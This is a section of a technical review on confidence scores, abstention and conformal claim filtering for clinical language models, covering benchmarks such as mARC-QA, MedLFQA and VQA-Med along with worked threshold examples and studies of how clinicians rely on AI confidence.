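A model can also be wrong because a case resembles many others but differs in one decisive detail. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tests this with 100 multiple-choice questions called mARC-QA, 53 of which include the option to seek more information. One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a risk of bleeding in the brain. But this patient was born without a brain, so such a bleed is impossible.

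DeepSeek-R1 answered 52% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. When asked about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 invented a cuff for the forehead.

The researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to 10 days, and used agreement among the answers as the confidence score. The leading models were overconfident. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), were much worse than their scores on ordinary clinical questions.

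These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may avoid many of the same errors. The researchers wrote the questions to cause mistakes, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary patients. Overconfidence alone doesn't show that the models failed to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

A more direct test would use pairs of questions. The tester starts with ordinary cases that the model answers correctly, then changes one fact in each so that the usual answer becomes wrong. If the model keeps the old answer with the same confidence, its confidence score reflects the familiar pattern rather than the new fact.

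### Questions that leave out something important

The right answer to "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" depends on the patient's other conditions and medicines. A model may assume a typical healthy adult and answer "yes" in every sample. Its confidence would be high, but the answer could be dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

A model can be uncertain because the question is unclear (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). More information from the patient can resolve only the first kind. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence scores can be used to identify unclear questions. They had a language model such as GPT-4o rewrite medical exam questions by removing details, making descriptions vaguer or adding mild contradictions. They then measured how well each method separated the unclear versions from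 the originals for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | AUROC across models and datasets |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Asking the model | 0.44 to 0.83 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.89 to 1.00 |

Semantic entropy and answer probability did little better than guessing, so a confident score is weak evidence that the question was clear. The trained classifier did very well, but it may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting. It may also have relied on question length, since removing details tends to shorten a question, and the comparison doesn't include length as a baseline.

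When the classifier flagged an unclear question, the researchers replaced it with the original to imitate a user who supplies the missing details. Accuracy rose by 5 to 18 percentage points, averaging 9.5. But every question in this test was unclear, so a system that always asked for more information would have detected them at least as well. The test shows that clarification helps, but it didn't measure how often the classifier would needlessly question users who had been clear.

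The classifier also can't detect a false fact, such as a wrong dose, in a clearly worded question. Because it scores only the question, a low score doesn't mean that the model can answer correctly.

Evaluators can test a confidence score for this problem by asking each question in a clear and an unclear version. If accuracy falls on the unclear versions but confidence doesn't, the system needs a separate check before it answers.

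### Length and question type

Some confidence scores depend on the form of an answer. A single token has no spread in probability, so CEBaG ranks a one-token "Yes" as most confident even if the model gave it a probability of only 0.51. This does not happen if the software also counts the marker that ends the answer.

This could make CEBaG look better than it is if short answers are usually right, or worse if they are often wrong. The published results don't settle the question. On VQA-RAD, including the yes/no questions lowered CEBaG's AUROC for all four models, by 0.2 to 6.0 points, so mixing the question types didn't inflate its score. But VASE's AUROC fell further on average, so CEBaG's lead grew from 4.8 to about 7 points. Asadi and colleagues give no results by answer length.

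A tester can check for a length effect by comparing correct and wrong answers only when they have the same question type and similar length. If group *g* has *r_g* correct answers, *w_g* wrong ones and an AUROC of *A_g*, the combined value is

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_g r_g w_g A_g}{\sum_g r_g w_g}$$

The table gives an invented example in which a detector always gives shorter answers more confidence.

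| Group | Correct | Wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, one token | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Open, 2 to 5 tokens | 30 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Open, more than 5 tokens | 20 | 45 | 0.65 |

The detector's AUROC is 0.72 across all answers but only 0.575 within the groups. Most of its apparent performance reflects the fact that short answers to easy questions are more often right, which a hospital could learn without a detector.

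## Setting a threshold and deciding what to withhold

To use confidence scores to decide which answers clinicians see, a hospital needs a rule, such as showing answers that score above 0.8 and withholding the rest. To set the cut-off, it first decides what error rate it can tolerate among the answers it shows. It then scores labelled answers not used to develop the detector and picks the lowest cut-off that meets the target, because a higher one would withhold more answers than necessary.

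Here is an invented example with 1,000 labelled answers, 700 of them correct.

| Cut-off | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Accuracy | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 160 | 80% | 60 |
| 0.7 | 600 | 72 | 88% | 172 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 32 | 92% | 332 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 10 | 95% | 510 |

A hospital that tolerates a 10% error rate would set the threshold at 0.8. Clinicians would still see 32 wrong answers, and more than half of the 600 withheld answers would be correct. The 8% error rate is an average over all answers above the threshold. Of the 200 answers scoring between 0.8 and 0.9, 22 (11%) are wrong.

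With 32 errors in 400 answers, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 6% to 11%, so the true rate could be above the limit. At a cut-off of 0.9, the interval is about 3% to 9%. A cautious hospital would choose 0.9 and show half as many answers. Whichever cut-off it chooses, the hospital should report accuracy and coverage together, as an accuracy-coverage curve does, and check the cut-off on new cases.

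### Filtering image questions by semantic entropy

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* applies such a rule to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers used 500 questions from VQA-Med-2019 and 206 diagnostic cases from their own hospital. They set the cut-offs in advance at about half and a quarter of the highest possible entropy, instead of deriving them from a tolerable error rate.

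| Model and cut-off | Questions answered | Left unanswered | Accuracy | Wrong answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 706 | 0% | 51.7% | 341 |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 499 | 29% | 65.9% | 170 |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 334 | 53% | 76.3% | 79 |
| GPT-4.1, none | 706 | 0% | 54.8% | 319 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 626 | 11% | 60.4% | 248 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 499 | 29% | 68.3% | 158 |

The paper lists 62.9% for GPT-4o at 0.6 and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at 0.3, but the figures above follow from its counts and reported gains.

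At the 0.3 cut-off, GPT-4o looks more accurate than GPT-4.1, but it also answers far fewer questions. GPT-4.1's answers vary less from sample to sample, so the same cut-off removes fewer of them. When each model answers 499 questions, GPT-4.1 is slightly more accurate. The researchers therefore advise calibrating the cut-off separately for each model.

Even the stricter cut-off is fairly loose. The entropy uses base-10 logarithms, so a question scores 0.29 and passes when nine samples give one answer and six give another.

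Much of the improvement comes from answering easier types of question. A quarter of the VQA-Med questions ask what abnormality the image shows, and GPT-4o got only 13.6% of these right. At a threshold of 0.3, it answered 11 of these 125 questions, compared with 114 of the 125 about the type of scan. If accuracy within each question type had stayed the same, this shift toward easier types would have raised GPT-4o's VQA-Med accuracy from 59.0% to about 73%. Accuracy actually rose to 79.0%, so the shift accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. For GPT-4.1, it accounts for nearly nine-tenths.

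Filtering at 0.3 left GPT-4o with 4 correct answers out of 11 on the abnormality questions and GPT-4.1 with 3 out of 31. A hospital could have achieved most of the overall gain by not asking these models about abnormalities. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and do not propose the cut-offs for clinical use. They estimate the cost with GPT-4o at $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing the 15 samples with one another.

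### Letting the model abstain

A hospital can also let the model decline to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added an abstention option to multiple-choice questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to make versions of the questions without information essential to the answer.

The study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives each question a set of plausible options instead of a single answer. Labelled questions determine how large the sets must be to contain the right option 90% of the time. The model is confident when the set has one option and less certain when it has more.

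For most models, adding the abstention option enlarged the sets more than removing essential information did. Part of this could be automatic, because an extra option gives the set one more possible member. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to abstention. Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode on.

Human annotators then reviewed some of the questions with missing information and judged that abstaining was right in 77.6% of cases. The model abstained in only 13.2% of those cases. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time.

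Machcha and colleagues take this to mean that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But if all three percentages come from the same questions, a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions and only 7 abstentions, so the result is very uncertain, but it gives no evidence that the model's abstentions were better than random.

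### Conformal factuality

Withholding a whole answer because of one doubtful claim wastes the rest of it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete individual claims instead, and choose the cut-off so that an answer has a set probability of containing no false claims. The method works with any confidence score:

1. Software splits each of *n* calibration answers into claims. The detector scores every claim, and a labeller marks it true or false.
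2. For each answer, the tester records *r*, the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none. Deleting every claim that scores *r* or less would leave only true ones.
3. The tester sorts the *n* values of *r* from lowest to highest and uses the one in position *k* as the cut-off:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

4. In each new answer, software deletes the claims that score at or below the cut-off and joins the rest into a text.

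Here α is the tolerated chance that a false claim remains, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine calibration answers have *r* values of 0, 0.10, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.91, and α is 0.2. Then *k* is 8 and the cut-off is 0.72.

If a new answer comes from the same kind of case, its own *r* is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps before, between and after these nine values. Eight of the gaps are below 0.72, so there is an 80% chance that every false claim is deleted. This holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores produce a high cut-off, which deletes more true claims.

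Stricter targets need more labelled answers. A 95% target requires at least 19 and a 99% target at least 99, because with fewer answers *k* is larger than *n* and the method has to delete everything.

In tests with GPT-4 on general questions, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of biographies with no false claims from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration set. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such averages are useful for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population but are less informative about individual cases. A 90% guarantee could hold even if answers were free of false claims 98% of the time for the four-fifths of patients with normal scans but only 58% of the time for everyone else.

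In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested a shared cut-off on texts generated by Mistral-7B. The cut-off met the target on average, but it was too strict for texts about inventions and too lax for texts about landmarks.

The guarantee also requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order could be shuffled without changing the statistics. A shift to sicker patients or an update to the model can break this assumption, and the hospital then has to recalibrate.

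The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If an AI judge labels the calibration claims, the guarantee is that the judge would accept the remaining claims, even if a physician would not.

Deleting claims can also damage the text around them. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the basic method treats each claim as true or false by itself. If software deletes "There is a nodule in the right upper lobe" but keeps "It has grown since the last scan", the second sentence no longer makes sense. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids such gaps by sampling answers that already meet a calibrated threshold. It reports that these answers are more useful than those produced by deletion at the same factuality target, especially when claims depend on one another.

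### Medical questions

In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested claim filtering on MedLFQA, a set of medical questions with long answers. They compared the basic method, an existing method that adapts the cut-off to each answer, and their own method, MACI. All three met the targets on average. The table shows the share of claims each method kept.

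| Target for answers with no false claims | Basic method | Adapted cut-off | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

The basic method deletes nearly everything because its cut-off depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration answer. MACI instead ranks an answer's claims by score, multiplies the scores from the top down, and keeps claims until the next one would push the product below the cut-off. With scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so a cut-off of 0.90 keeps three claims. Each score combines ratings from three language models, and each group of questions has its own cut-off.

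The separate cut-offs also made the results more even across groups. In the group of answers most likely to contain false claims, the basic method left only 73% free of them at the 80% target, compared with 80% for MACI.

A hospital might accept a few false claims in exchange for fuller answers. Prinster and colleagues therefore control the average share of retained claims that are false. This share is harder to calibrate because raising the cut-off can increase it. If an answer has a true claim scored 0.8 and a false one scored 0.9, a cut-off of 0.85 removes the true claim and raises the false share from 50% to 100%. Their method starts at the strictest cut-off and lowers it, stopping before the estimated share exceeds the limit. On GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to MedLFQA questions, the method stayed within every limit tested and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

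### Drug labels and radiology reports

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) applied cut-offs to extracted facts such as drug names and findings. GPT-4.1 extracted 110,664 scored items from 1,000 US drug labels, and GPT-5-mini judged 97.7% of them fully supported. With all label sections pooled, accepting every item therefore stayed within a 5% error limit.

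Pooling the sections hid a serious weakness in those on use in children, where only 74.3% of the 1,954 items were correct, so the pooled rule would accept about 500 wrong ones. With a separate cut-off for each section, the same 5% limit rejected every item about use in children, 60% of those about drug interactions and 42% of those about contraindications.

Radiology reports were harder. The researchers used physicians' annotations to check the items that GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick extracted from 100 reports. At a 5% limit, both models had to reject every item. At 10%, GPT-4.1 rejected 59% and Llama 20%. Llama needed less filtering partly because its extractions were more accurate.

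Neither model met the 10% limit on the test data, where 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted items and 13.0% of Llama's were wrong. The method used the lowest cut-off that met the limit on the calibration half, with no margin for chance, which could explain the overshoot.

### Empty answers and changed data

Conformal factuality counts an answer with no claims as a success, because it contains no false ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers on biographies, mathematics problems and general questions.

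Counting empty answers as successes also makes the guarantee sound stronger than it is. Suppose filtering meets a 90% target on 100 answers but leaves 60 of them empty. Those 60 count toward the 90 successes, so only 30 of the 40 answers with text, or 75%, are fully true. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers, their accuracy, and whether the remaining text still answers the question.

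They also tested filtering on answers that differed from the calibration data. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Replacing some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones lowered accuracy sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored it, but left many more answers empty.

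The same weakness appeared in medical answers when Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easier questions and tested it on harder ones. The target was for 80% of answers to be free of false claims, but only 65% to 77% met that standard across the three risk groups. Reweighting the calibration data to resemble the test data raised the range to 75% to 84%, although the share in the highest-risk group fell from 77% to 75%.

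A score may not predict accuracy in real use. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that neither the model's confidence nor its entropy was associated with better diagnostic accuracy in a primary care clinic, although confidence rose as the conversations went on. A cut-off on either score would have withheld diagnoses without making the rest more reliable.

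### The cost of silence

Withholding a true finding can harm a patient as much as showing a false one. If *p* is the probability that a claim is true, *C_f* the harm from showing it when it is false, and *C_m* the harm from withholding it when it is true, showing it does less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If missing a pneumothorax does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the hospital should show a claim that one is present whenever its probability is above 10%. For a minor finding where the two harms are equal, the cut-off is 50%. A single cut-off of 90% for all findings would hide a pneumothorax to which the model assigns a probability of 60%. These cut-offs require calibrated probabilities, because a model can rank claims correctly from least to most likely without giving an accurate probability for each one.

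Deleting findings is especially risky in radiology reports, because readers may assume that a finding is absent if the report doesn't mention it. The cut-offs that Shrestha and Kim calculated for each category rejected all the findings that the models had labelled uncertain, which are often the reason for another scan. The researchers send rejected findings to a person for review instead of deleting them. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also suggest using a model's confidence to guide experts as they check a report.

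*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) uses conformal methods to guarantee that a summary keeps important content. A hospital that filters claims could set a limit for lost findings the same way it sets one for false claims.

### How clinicians respond to confidence scores

Flagging helps only if clinicians use the flags well. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 28 health professionals made breast cancer decisions with AI advice. High confidence scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the AI's advice.

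Even moderate confidence scores can change decisions. In a very small study of breast imaging, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists reported revising their initial decision when the AI showed 70% to 80% certainty and a plausible heatmap of the image.

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. When they also saw the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Faster review benefits patients only if the physicians still catch the inaccurate outlines.

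The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Confidence signals were among the factors that influenced this match, but three of the 11 also found over-reliance or related biases.

Physicians can also treat other features of an answer, such as citations, as signs of reliability. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, compared with 34% without a citation), but those who had been right were less likely to resist incorrect advice (35%, compared with 92%).

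A filter could have a similar effect without showing any score, because clinicians may assume that the answers it lets through are safe. The study that filtered radiology questions by entropy leaves this possibility to future user studies. In its test, nearly a quarter of the GPT-4o answers that passed the stricter cut-off were wrong.
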